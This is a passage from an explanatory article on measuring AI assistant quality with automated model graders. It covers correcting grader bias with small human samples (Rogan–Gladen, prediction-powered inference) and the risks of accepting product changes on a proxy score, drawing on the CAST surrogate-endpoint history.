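- If forced-choice labels already exist, collect both kinds of rating on a small subset and use it to estimate what the other raters would also have accepted.

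The study tested nine commercial models as graders on 11 rating tasks. The grader chosen for its agreement with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse in use than the one chosen by the study's method. The 31% figure is the largest loss observed, not the typical one. The data sets contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to simulate which other options people would have accepted.

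In an earlier version of the paper, Guerdan and colleagues compared five graders for filtering toxic comments. The best choice depended on how many of the raters who chose "not toxic or hard to say" were assumed to also accept "toxic". If up to 20% would, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on ordinary agreement and was also the best filter. At 30%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched people's filtering decisions on 55% of comments, while Mistral Small matched them on 84%.

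The researchers' preferred measure failed in the opposite case, when none of those raters would have accepted "toxic". It selected Mistral Small, which matched only 6% of decisions, while Claude matched 61%. A team therefore needs real data on what its raters would accept before it changes its measure of agreement.

In simulations, random rater error affected the choice of grader less than forcing raters to pick one option did, because it lowered every grader's agreement with the raters in a similar way. Clearer options also reduced the number of labels needed. One rating per item on a fully specified task worked as well for selecting graders as three per item on an ambiguous task.

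### What agreement with people can prove

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, question the human standard more broadly. Researchers usually defend a grader by showing that its scores correlate with human scores. This argument, which measurement theorists call convergent validity, works only if the human scores measure the right thing. They cite a review of twenty years of evaluations of machine-written text, which found vague instructions to raters and definitions of quality that were inconsistent or missing. A grader's scores may correlate with such ratings because both reflect polish rather than the intended quality.

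Chehbouni and colleagues use the example of SummEval, a set of human-rated summaries that researchers often use to check automated graders. The original raters compared five summaries at a time and marked fluency from 1 to 5, using a written definition. Of three later papers on graders, one used that definition but added irrelevant material about "disfluency", one wrote its own and one gave none. In these papers, graders also marked summaries singly or in pairs, on scales such as 1–3 or 1–100. The people and the graders were doing different tasks, so the correlation between their scores is hard to interpret. Chehbouni and colleagues selected their examples to support a position. The examples weaken the usual evidence that graders are valid, but do not show that the graders' verdicts are wrong.

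The opposing view is that a grader with a precise rubric can apply one standard more consistently than a single rater can. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether assistants support users' control over their own decisions, offers fairly good evidence for this. Its researchers had 468 crowd workers rate 900 replies, with about five ratings per reply. The grader's agreement with the average human score was 0.58 (Krippendorff's alpha), while a single worker's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. When the researchers reviewed cases where the grader and the workers disagreed, they tended to side with the grader, though the grader was their own. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) likewise found that language models' labels matched those of human coders about as well as the coders' labels matched each other, while crowd workers' labels matched the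 coders' less well.

But consistent judgements can still be inaccurate. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), five models unanimously gave full marks to 13 answers that the human marker gave zero. They still did so for two answers when they were given the correct solution.

To check whether the human labels are a sound standard for a given task, a team needs evidence from a source other than the grader and the original raters. In the running example, the grader and the panel disagree on 825 of 10,000 replies. The team could give 100 of these to new experts, with ample time and no indication of which verdict came from the grader. If the new experts mostly side with the grader, the panel's labels are the weaker standard for such replies. The experts should also review some replies on which the grader and the panel agreed, because both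 could be wrong.

The team can also create cases with known answers. It could take sound replies and add praise that the user has not earned, or change only their length or tone. A good judge should change its verdict when unearned praise is added, but not when only length or tone changes. The team can test its experts and its grader on the same pairs. If carefully briefed experts still split evenly over a reply, more labels will not produce a right answer, and the team has to define "sound" more precisely or report the split.

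## How can a small human sample correct a proxy, and how many labels does it save?

Suppose the team in the running example trusts its panel's verdicts but can afford only 300 of them. Statistical methods can combine those 300 with the grader's verdicts on thousands of replies. These methods remove the grader's bias and, if the grader is good, give a more precise estimate than averaging the 300 panel verdicts alone.

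### Why more grader labels do not remove the bias

The grader in the running example gives a pass rate of 60.25% when the true rate is 65%, because it passes 90% of sound replies and 5% of unsound ones:

0.65 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.05 = 0.6025

More grader labels make this wrong figure more precise but don't correct it. With 100 labels, a 95% confidence interval (a range that should contain the true value in 95% of samples) runs from about 51% to 70%, which includes the true value. With 10,000 labels, the interval narrows to between 59.3% and 61.2% and no longer includes the true value.

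Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect grader tends to overstate low pass rates and understate high ones. The grader in the example would pass 13.5% of an assistant's replies if 10% were sound, and under 86% if 95% were sound. Its two kinds of error cancel only when a third of replies are sound.

In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) measured how misleading such intervals can be. They used six collections of machine translations in which people had scored every output, so the true gap between any two translation systems was known. They drew repeated samples and estimated the gap from an automated grader's scores alone. The 95% intervals were very narrow, but only about 30% of them contained the true gap.

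### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A team that knows its grader's sensitivity and specificity can reverse the calculation above. In general:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect diagnostic tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

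In the example, this is (0.6025 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.5525 / 0.85, or exactly 65%.

The denominator, called Youden's J, is the grader's pass rate for sound replies minus its pass rate for unsound ones. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the numerator. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a J of only 0.09 when the model Mistral Large graded Gemma 3's answers to biology questions, which makes any such error about eleven times larger. The estimate of J was also so uncertain that the true value could have been zero.

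In practice the team has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from its human sample, which adds uncertainty. Of 300 randomly chosen replies, the panel would find about 195 sound and 105 unsound. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as:

variance = [p(1 − p)/N + t² × sens(1 − sens)/n₁ + (1 − t)² × spec(1 − spec)/n₀] / J²

Here p is the observed rate over N grader labels, t is the true rate, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of sound and unsound replies in the human sample. With N = 10,000, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of ±3.8 points. The 300 panel labels alone would give ±5.4 points, and the team would need about 600 to reach ±3.8 without a grader. Over 90% of the remaining variance comes from the two terms that depend on the human sample, so more grader labels would hardly narrow the margin.

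*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers, which a grader classified as similar or not. The researchers estimated the grader's sensitivity from 70 labelled pairs and its specificity from 94. To account for uncertainty in those estimates, they repeated the calculation 10,000 times with a new sample of papers and new values for sensitivity and specificity. If the grader classified fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar, the formula would give a negative number, so they set the corrected share to zero.

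With a weak grader, the corrected estimate can be less precise than one based on the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues worked out when this happens, assuming unlimited grader labels. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the correction to improve precision, and at that level it does so only when about half the outputs are good. They tested seven models as graders of chatbot comparisons from Arena, and none was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

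### Prediction-powered inference

A second method does not need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced it for any setting with many machine predictions and a few trusted labels. Our team would use it as follows:

1. Choose 300 replies at random for the panel, and have the grader judge those 300 and 10,000 others.
2. Calculate the grader's pass rate on the 10,000. Suppose it is 60.25%.
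3. On the 300, subtract the grader's pass rate from the panel's. Suppose the panel passes 189 replies (63%) and the grader 174 (58%), a difference of 5 points.
4. Add this difference to the grader's rate on the 10,000, which gives 65.25%.

The panel's sample alone would have given an estimate of 63%. The grader passed a smaller share of those 300 replies than of the other 10,000, which suggests that the sample was slightly worse than average, so the method adjusts the panel's figure upwards. Because the 300 replies are a random sample, the adjusted estimate is unbiased whatever mistakes the grader makes. The method also works for marks on a scale, whereas the Rogan–Gladen formula above is for pass-or-fail verdicts.

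If the grader is poor, adding its full adjustment can make the estimate worse than the panel's average. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the adjustment a weight:

estimate = panel's rate on the 300 + weight × (grader's rate on the 10,000 − grader's rate on the 300)

A weight of 0 ignores the grader, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The best weight is the covariance between the grader's and panel's verdicts, divided by the variance of the grader's verdicts and by (1 + n/N), where n is the number of panel labels and N the number of further grader labels. In the example it is about 0.78, so the estimate becomes 63 + 0.78 × 2.25, or about 64.8%. With this weight, the variance is:

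variance = variance from panel labels alone × (1 − r² × N/(n + N))

where r is the correlation between the grader's and panel's verdicts. The squared correlation is the share of the variation in the panel's verdicts that the grader's verdicts can predict. The team can average that part over all 10,300 replies, but it has only 300 replies from which to estimate the rest.

For the running example, r is about 0.83 and r² about 0.686:

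- N/(n + N) = 10,000 / 10,300 = 0.971
- 1 − 0.686 × 0.971 = 0.334
- 300 / 0.334 ≈ 900

The 300 panel labels now give about the same precision as 900 would alone, and the margin of error falls from ±5.4 to ±3.1 points. The panel costs $2,400 and grading all 10,300 replies costs $206, a total of $2,606. Buying 900 panel labels would cost $7,200.

The table shows how quickly the benefit of extra grader labels runs out:

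| Further grader labels | Total cost | Roughly equivalent panel labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2,400 | 300 |
| 1,000 | $2,426 | 640 |
| 10,000 | $2,606 | 900 |
| 100,000 | $4,406 | 950 |
| Unlimited | – | 960 |

Increasing the grader labels from 10,000 to 100,000 costs $1,800 and adds the equivalent of about 50 panel labels. If the team spent that $1,800 on 225 more panel labels instead, its evidence would be equivalent to about 1,500 panel labels in total.

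With the same data, prediction-powered inference is more precise here than the Rogan–Gladen correction, whose estimate was as precise as one from about 600 panel labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) finds the same advantage more generally for pass-or-fail verdicts. One reason is that the Rogan–Gladen correction uses the human sample only to estimate the grader's error rates, and does not use the panel's 63% pass rate on that sample.

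The Rogan–Gladen formula ignores that pass rate, which is an advantage when the human sample comes from a different population of replies. Suppose the team reuses its old labels after the share of sound replies has risen to 80%, and the grader's sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same. The grader will now pass 73% of replies, which the formula correctly converts to 80%. Unweighted prediction-powered inference would add the old average difference of 4.75 points and give 77.75%, which is too low because the average difference is now 7 points. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen formula for this reason.

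### How much a grader can save

When grader labels are plentiful, the fraction of human labels saved is roughly r², where r is the correlation between the grader's labels and the human labels. A correlation of 0.9 saves 81% of them, 0.7 saves 49% and 0.3 saves 9%. In Xu and Sun's Arena comparisons involving GPT-4-1106-Preview, GPT-5.2's choices had a correlation of 0.18 with users' votes, which would save about 3%.

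Gao and colleagues derive the same rule for comparing two systems, using the correlation between the human and automated score differences on the same inputs. They propose choosing the grader with the highest average squared correlation across pairs of systems. A grader whose scores are negatively correlated with people's can also save labels, because the method can give it a negative weight. In their translation data, the corrected intervals contained the true gap between systems about 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from human scores alone. Corrections using BLEU, an older metric based on word overlap, narrowed the intervals much less than those using MetricX, a stronger metric.

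Thousands of labels from a weak grader can add very little to a small human sample. *The RAT* (von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues, 2026) evaluated systems that look up documents before answering. One test estimated how often a system behaved appropriately, which meant answering correctly when it had found the necessary documents and declining to answer when it had not. Adding 5,000 labels from GPT-4o mini, a small model released in 2024, to 200 human-labelled cases narrowed the 95% interval only from 0.094 to 0.080, and the average error of the estimate hardly changed. If interval width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, about 75 more human labels would have narrowed the interval as much. The grader recognised 88% of this system's correct answers but also accepted 43% of the incorrect ones.

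Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved a more general limit in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. Their result covers pass-or-fail verdicts on a random sample, where the grader agrees with the true verdicts at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task. Under these conditions r² cannot exceed 0.5, so the grader can save at most half the human labels, however many outputs it grades.

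Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and its grader makes 100 mistakes. In the best case, the grader fails all 100 wrong answers, and its mistakes are 100 correct answers that it also fails. Even then, half of the answers it fails are correct, r² is only 0.44, and each human label adds as much precision as 1.8 labels would without the grader. Dorner and colleagues also prove that no other unbiased method using the same pass-or-fail labels can do better than optimally weighted prediction-powered inference, unless it uses further information about the outputs.

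The limit does not currently apply to the running example, because the grader agrees with the panel on 92% of replies and only 65% of replies are sound. The grader makes the panel's 300 labels as informative as about 900 labels alone. Suppose the assistant improves until 95% of its replies are sound, while the grader keeps the same sensitivity and specificity. The grader would then agree with the panel on about 90% of replies, which is below the assistant's success rate, and its correlation with the panel would fall to 0.53. The 300 labels would be only as informative as about 410 labels alone. The margin of error without the grader would be smaller than it is now, because the panel's verdicts would vary less, but the grader would reduce it by much less.

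Dorner and colleagues measured the savings on real benchmarks. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, they replaced the answer key with a strong model's answers. The value of a true label more than doubled only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 replaced expert raters, the value never doubled. Letting the judge express its confidence as a probability helped somewhat. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact savings are out of date, but the proof does not depend on the choice of models.

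A grader can exceed the limit if judging is much easier than the task. For graders that give probabilities, Dorner and colleagues show that one making half as many mistakes as the evaluated model could reduce the number of human labels needed by up to a factor of four. Checking a finished proof or a cited fact may be easy enough for this, but recognising subtle flattery may not be, particularly if the grader was trained in a similar way to the assistant and has the same weakness.

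### Planning the human sample

Kim turns the variance formula into a way to plan a study. The team first works out how many expert labels it would need without a grader, n*. If the grader judges N outputs in total, the number that experts must also label is:

expert labels needed = N × (1 − r²) / (N/n* − r²)

With n* = 200 and r² = 0.70, a study with 2,000 grader labels needs 65 expert labels. If the budget allows 100 expert labels, 400 grader labels are enough. The number of expert labels needed cannot fall below n* × (1 − r²), which is 60 here. If a small pilot study overestimates r², the main study will have too few expert labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns against a worse planning error, counting machine predictions as trusted labels. A study planned this way would be too small to detect the effects it was designed to find.

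Experts can also review more of the outputs for which the grader is less reliable. Kim gives an example with two types of output, 500 of each, where r² is 0.8 for the first type and 0.3 for the second. To match the precision of 200 expert labels, the best plan needs 94 reviews, 33 of the first type and 61 of the second. A poor allocation of 150 and 45 needs 195 reviews for the same precision. An even split needs only about 101 by Kim's formula, so the best plan saves about seven reviews over an even split. Across the cases Kim examined, the largest saving over an even split was 12.9%, where the grader was very good on one type and nearly useless on the other.

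The best plan samples each type in proportion to the square root of 1 − r². Reviewers must still choose outputs at random within each type, and each label's weight must be inversely proportional to its chance of selection. Otherwise the difficult outputs would have too much influence on the average.

To compare two systems, Gao and colleagues recommend having people score both on the same inputs. Using different inputs for each system raised the variance of the corrected estimate by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset. They also found that the standard significance test could produce too many false positives when the human sample was small. In those cases they recommend a permutation test, which repeatedly reverses the signs of individual score differences at random to see how large a gap chance alone could produce.

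Sometimes a team needs only a pass-or-fail decision about the whole system. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to convert a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the rate at which a grader reports failures. Suppose the team will release the assistant only if it can show that fewer than 40% of replies are unsound, and the grader fails 95% of unsound replies and 10% of sound ones. If exactly 40% of replies were unsound, the grader would be expected to fail 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 44% of all replies. The team must then set the limit below 44% to allow for uncertainty, including in the grader's error rates.

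The grader fails 39.75% of the assistant's replies. If the team estimated the grader's error rates from 100 panel labels, its adjusted limit would be about 39.5% and the assistant would narrowly fail. With 300 labels and the same estimates, the limit would be about 41.3% and the assistant would pass. If the team knew the error rates exactly, the limit would be 43.2%. The limits differ because the team has to estimate the grader's accuracy, and it can reduce the difference only by collecting more human labels.

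### Reusing a correction on a new system

Reusing an earlier correction avoids the expense of collecting a new human sample for every version of a system, but it can reverse the result of a comparison. Fiedler shows that this can happen when the grader is more accurate on one version than on another.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose that teams test each new system before they reuse a correction. Their method has two main steps:

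1. **Calibration.** Collect costly labels for a sample of one system's outputs, and fit a rule that turns the grader's score into an estimate of the costly label. The basic rule can only rise or stay level as the grader's score rises. A more flexible version also takes the length of the reply into account, since graders often favour long replies.
2. **Audit.** For each new system, collect about 50 to 200 costly labels and subtract the rule's predictions from them. If the average difference is clearly not zero, the rule is biased for that system. The team should then fit a new rule or decline to report an absolute score.

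Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on 4,961 prompts from Arena and five systems: Llama 3.3 70B as the base, an identical copy with a different random seed, the same model with a different prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a version instructed to be unhelpful. The cheap grader was GPT-4.1 nano. The costly labels came from GPT-5 rather than people, at about 16 times the price of the cheap grader. The experiment therefore shows how well a cheap model's scores predict a stronger model's scores, but provides no direct evidence about predicting human judgement.

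Calibration made the largest difference to the confidence intervals. The 95% intervals based on the cheap grader's raw scores contained GPT-5's average score in 0% of cases. Fitting the calibration rule and then treating it as exact raised coverage only to between 15% and 52%. Landesberg and Narayan reached about 95% coverage by refitting the rule on many random resamples of the data and adding the rule's average error on the labelled sample, much as prediction-powered inference does. These figures exclude the unhelpful system, for which they expected calibration to fail.

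The improvement in rankings was smaller. Averaged over all sample sizes and labelling rates, the raw scores put 91% of pairs of systems in the right order, and the calibrated scores 94%. When GPT-5 labelled 5% of the outputs, calibration reached 99% accuracy at about a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. But one of the five systems was deliberately bad, which made some pairs easy to rank.

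The audit passed three of the four new systems and failed the unhelpful one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the calibration rule overestimated GPT-5's scores for that system by 0.31 on average. The rule was fitted to ordinary replies, and replies written to be confusing tended to get lower GPT-5 scores for the same grader score. Even with this error, the unhelpful system was poor enough to keep its place in the ranking. In a separate test on programming problems, the audit also detected a smaller bias when GPT-4o mini graded its own code.

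Landesberg and Narayan also compared calibration with the Rogan–Gladen correction on 9,999 preference comparisons from Arena. The margin of error was about ±1.5 points with calibration and ±13.5 with Rogan–Gladen. The Rogan–Gladen margin was wider because the grader's J was only about 0.41 and because turning its scores into pass-or-fail verdicts discarded useful information. But Rogan–Gladen was more accurate when the calibration sample had a different mix of verdicts from the test data. The true rate was about 51%. When the rate in the calibration sample was 30% or 70%, calibration was off by 14 points, while the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed within a point of the truth on average.

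An audit with a small sample can miss a real bias in the grader. Suppose our team calibrates its grader and audits a new version with 100 panel labels, for $800. If the grader predicts the panel's verdicts as well as before, the average difference between grader and panel has a margin of error of about ±5 points, and the audit would miss a true five-point bias about half the time. Detecting that bias reliably would take about 400 labels, more than the 300 the team used to correct the original estimate. The team would do better to label a fresh sample and correct the new version's estimate directly.

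## Can a change to a system be accepted on the proxy's verdict alone?

A change that raises a grader's pass rate may still make the assistant worse. A team that changes its assistant every week may want to rely on the pass rate alone, because correcting the grader for each new version takes hundreds of panel labels. Medical researchers have faced the same problem for decades with surrogate endpoints, which are quick measurements that stand in for the outcomes patients care about. They have found that a treatment can improve the surrogate while harming the patient.

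### The CAST trial

People who survive a heart attack often have extra, irregular heartbeats, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. It therefore seemed reasonable that drugs which suppress these beats would save lives, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. Its *Preliminary report* (1989) describes how 2,309 patients first tried one or more of three drugs. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats in 1,727 of them (75%), and only these patients entered the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to take the drug or a placebo.

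After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on the drugs encainide and flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The researchers stopped that part of the trial. A follow-up trial of the third drug also ended early because more patients died on it, as *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* recounts.

The surrogate measurements were correct. Irregular beats predicted death, and the drugs suppressed them in the patients who entered the trial. But the drugs also affected survival in some other way, which researchers could not detect by counting irregular beats.

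### Prentice's criterion and the surrogate paradox

In the same year, the statistician Ross Prentice published a criterion for surrogates, which requires that treated and untreated patients with the same surrogate value have the same chances of each outcome. The surrogate then accounts for all of the treatment's effect on the outcome. If the heart drugs harmed patients by a route other than the beats, the beats could not meet this criterion.

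Harm is possible even when a drug works only through the surrogate. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, give an example with invented numbers, which they take from earlier work by Chen and colleagues. There are two kinds of patient, and doctors cannot tell them apart:

| | 70% of patients | 30% of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of suppressed beats without the drug | 2% | 98% |
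| Chance of suppressed beats with the drug | 99% | 79% |
| Chance of survival if the beats continue | 98% | 0% |
| Chance of survival if the beats stop | 99% | 98% |

The drug lowers survival by 5 points, from 97.4% to 92.5%, even though on average it raises the rate of suppression by 62 points and suppression raises survival by 30 points. Multiplying those two effects would wrongly predict a gain of about 19 points. The drug raises suppression most in patients whose survival hardly depends on it, and makes suppression less likely in those who need it to survive. This is the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate, the surrogate improves the outcome, and the treatment still makes the outcome worse.

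Similarly, a new version of an assistant might flatter users less in small talk, where flattery does little harm, but more when they ask about money or health. Its overall rate of flattery could fall while the harm to users increased.

Prentice's comparison would expose the problem in the table. Of the patients whose beats continued, about 97% would survive without the drug and only 10% with it. But doctors can make that comparison only if they know who died while taking the new drug, and they used the surrogate to avoid waiting for deaths.

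Yin and colleagues derive a check that needs outcomes only from patients on the older treatment. To pass, the surrogate's effect on the outcome must be positive and exceed a threshold that depends on the data. In the example, the threshold is about 37 points and the effect of suppression is 30, so the check does not rule out harm. The basic version assumes that the drug works only through the surrogate, which was probably untrue of the drugs in CAST. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists conditions that rule out the paradox without this assumption, but one of them again concerns how treated patients fare compared with untreated patients with the same surrogate value.

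### Comparing effects across many trials

Later work compares results across many trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. If the treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also had larger effects on the outcome, the surrogate has trial-level surrogacy. In *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices*, Stijven and Gilbert (2026) call this approach the gold standard. It needs only average effects, which randomised trials can estimate. In *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody can observe how one patient would have fared both with and without a treatment. Criteria that depend on individual effects therefore rest on assumptions that no trial can verify.

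Comparing trials requires its own assumption, that past and future trials come from one population. Stijven and Gilbert examine antibody levels as a surrogate for protection against COVID-19. They define their population as all late-stage vaccine trials that could have taken place in 2020–2021, and accept that this is vague. Even a strong result would not justify relying on antibodies for a vaccine that works differently or for later variants of the virus.

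The same limit applies to evidence against a treatment. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, accepts that CAST justified a warning for patients like those in the trial, but argues that doctors extended it to other heart conditions without direct evidence.

### Four claims about a proxy

Schultzberg applies this reasoning to AI products. His paper separates four claims that a team might make about an evaluation:

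| Level | What the team claims | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The grader's verdicts on single replies match people's | Replies that both have judged |
| Cross-system | The proxy ranks different models as people do | Benchmark scores and people's preferences |
| Unit | Within one experiment, the proxy accounts for a change's whole effect on users' outcomes | Proxy and outcome for the same users |
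| Trial | A change's effect on the proxy predicts its effect on the outcome | Many past changes and their effects on both |

To release a change on the proxy's verdict alone, a team needs support for the trial-level claim that a change's effect on the proxy predicts its effect on the real outcome. Most validation studies support only claims about outputs or about the ranking of systems. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) treats close agreement between grader and people as necessary but not sufficient for explanations on a viewing service to help its members. The service therefore ran a five-week A/B test, which randomly assigned tens of millions of members to different versions. Sessions in which people found something to watch rose by 0.3%, so the well-graded explanations did help slightly in this case.

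A fixed set of test prompts also misses any change in how users behave in response to a new model. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) shows that comparing two versions of a model on fixed prompts cannot by itself predict the result of an A/B test, because each version leads people to send different prompts.

A small example shows how unit-level and trial-level surrogacy can come apart. Suppose the proxy is the number of messages a user sends, and the outcome is how much the user gets done. A team has tried four changes:

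| Change | Effect on messages | Work gained per extra message | Effect on work done |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| D | +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

People send more messages under changes A and C because they are making progress, and under B and D because they have to repeat themselves. In every experiment the change affects work only through the number of messages, so Prentice's criterion holds each time. But the effect on messages does not predict whether the next change will help, because each size of increase occurred once with a gain in work and once with a loss.

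The reverse can also happen. Suppose each change shifts messages and work by equal amounts on average, but the two are otherwise unrelated among users. The effect on messages then perfectly predicts the effect on work across changes, but Prentice's criterion fails because one user's message count is too noisy to account for the change's effect on that user's work.

### A rule for accepting, rejecting or testing a change

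Schultzberg turns trial-level surrogacy into a decision rule. His illustration is a customer-support assistant. The proxy is a grader's verdict on whether replies resolve a customer's problem, and the outcome is the share of problems that are really resolved, with no handover to a person and no further contact within seven days. The numbers are invented. The rule works as follows:

1. **Collect past changes of the same kind.** For each, the team needs an estimated effect on the grader's score and an estimated effect on the outcome from an A/B test. The example has 200.
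2. **Remove the sampling noise.** Both estimates are noisy, which weakens the visible relationship through the attenuation that Spearman described. Here 80% of the variance in the grader effects is real, and 50% of the variance in the outcome effects. A true squared correlation of 0.6 therefore appears as 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. The team subtracts the known noise from each variance to recover an estimate of the true value.
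3. **Predict the outcome of the new change.** In the example, the predicted effect on real resolutions is 0.05 + 0.093 × (measured gain − 0.5) percentage points. The true effect varies around this prediction with a standard deviation of 0.22.
4. **Choose a tolerable risk and set the thresholds.** The team accepts a change if the chance that it brings no benefit is at most 10%, and rejects it if the chance that it brings a benefit is at most 10%. It tests everything else on users.

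The risk falls slowly as the grader's score rises:

| Measured change in the grader's score | Predicted effect on resolutions | Chance of no benefit or harm |
|---|---|---|
| −3.02 points | −0.28 | 90% |
| 0 | 0.00 | 49% |
| +1 | +0.10 | 33% |
| +2 | +0.19 | 19% |
| +2.94 | +0.28 | 10% |
| +4 | +0.38 | 4% |

The team would accept changes that score +2.94 or more and reject those that score −3.02 or less. It would accept about 14% of changes and reject 6%, so 80% would still need an A/B test. The accepted changes would raise resolutions by 0.38 points on average, compared with 0.05 for all changes, but about one in twenty of them would bring no benefit.

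The number of experiments the rule saves depends mostly on the strength of the relationship. With a true squared correlation of 0.9, the upper threshold falls to 1.85 points and the rule settles 43% of changes. With 0.3, the threshold rises to 4.84 points and the rule settles only 3%. Halving the noise in the grader score also helps, lowering the original threshold from 2.94 to 2.36 points.

In practice the team has to estimate the relationship, and few teams have a long enough record of past changes to do it well. Schultzberg simulated logs of 100 past changes each and set the rule's target risk at 5%. The rule's error rate was below the target on average, but exceeded it in 20% of the logs. With 400 past changes per log, it exceeded the target in 6%.

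### When the rule's assumptions fail

The rule assumes that the next change comes from the same population as the past ones, that errors in the two measurements are unrelated and of known size, and that true effects follow a bell curve. Schultzberg simulated several departures from this model, with 200 past changes and a target risk of 10%:

| Departure from the model | True squared correlation | Average estimate | Share of accepted changes with no benefit |
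|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% |
| Reported noise is 20% too low | 0.60 | 0.34 | 2% |
| Errors in the two measures correlate at 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 12% |
| One change in five follows a weaker relationship | 0.33 | 0.34 | 26% |

Understating the noise makes the rule too cautious, so the team runs extra experiments, but users are not harmed. Correlated errors are more dangerous, and a team could easily introduce them by grading the same conversations that its A/B test measures. In the last row, the estimated correlation is almost right, but the rule still fails badly because one average relationship does not describe all the changes.

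Combining different kinds of change can even produce a correlation that is absent within each kind. Suppose that large model upgrades usually raise both the grader's score and the outcome, while small prompt edits usually lower both. In Schultzberg's version of this case, the squared correlation between the effects on the two measures is zero for each kind of change but 0.81 when a team combines them. The combined correlation reflects only the difference between upgrades and edits, which the team already knew about, so the proxy doesn't help the team distinguish good edits from bad ones. Benchmarks that rank very different models correctly may have the same weakness when a team uses them to judge small changes to a single product.

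A log that contains only changes that passed an earlier check on the grader's score is also misleading. Its scores cover a narrower range, so subtracting the full noise variance can remove more variance than the scores contain. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the "corrected" squared correlation is 1 when the true value is 0.6.

Schultzberg also tried the rule on 183 real headline changes from the Upworthy Research Archive, a collection of experiments in which a media site showed readers different headlines for the same article and counted clicks. The proxy was GPT-4o mini's rating of how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked. Both measures were fairly precise, but the corrected squared correlation between them was only 0.023. Accepting a headline under the rule would have required a gain of 134 points on a 100-point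 scale, so every change needed an experiment.

This result is weak evidence about graders in general, because the grader rated clarity, and a clear headline doesn't necessarily attract clicks. It does show that the rule can detect an unhelpful proxy. The grader's scores were highly precise, but the team would have learned little from that precision.

### When the grader is less accurate on the new version

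Even a change's effect on the grader's score can have the wrong sign. In the running example, suppose the panel would pass 63% of the old version's replies and 65% of the new version's. The grader fails 95% of unsound replies from either version. It passes 90% of the old version's sound replies but only 87% of the new version's, perhaps because the new version writes in a style that the grader likes less. Its pass rates are:

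- old version: 0.63 × 0.90 + 0.37 × 0.05 = 58.55%
- new version: 0.65 × 0.87 + 0.35 × 0.05 = 58.30%

A real gain of 2 points reads as a loss of 0.25 points. If the grader had been equally accurate on both versions, it would have shown a gain of 1.7 points. In general:

measured change = J × true change + change in sensitivity × new sound share − change in specificity × new unsound share

where J is Youden's J for the old version, here 0.85. This gives 0.85 × 2 − 3 × 0.65 = −0.25. Neither extra grader labels nor the noise correction in Schultzberg's rule would remove this error.

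If the team knew only that the grader's sensitivity and specificity differed by at most three points between versions, a measured loss of 0.25 points would be consistent with any true effect from −3.8 to +3.2 points. To narrow that range, the panel has to label replies from both versions. Estimating the gap in sensitivity to within three points takes about 870 sound replies from each version, which requires roughly 1,350 panel labels per version and costs over $21,000 in total. A grader's verdict on a two-point gain is therefore hard to trust without a large human sample, but a ten-point gain would still be a gain after an error of this size.

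### Hidden drift and random audits

Once a team starts to use the rule, it runs A/B tests only on changes with middling scores. If changes with very high scores stop helping users, for example because developers have learned what the grader scores highly, the team will have no experiment that shows it. Schultzberg proves that data from the tested changes are compatible with any failure rate among the changes accepted without a test.

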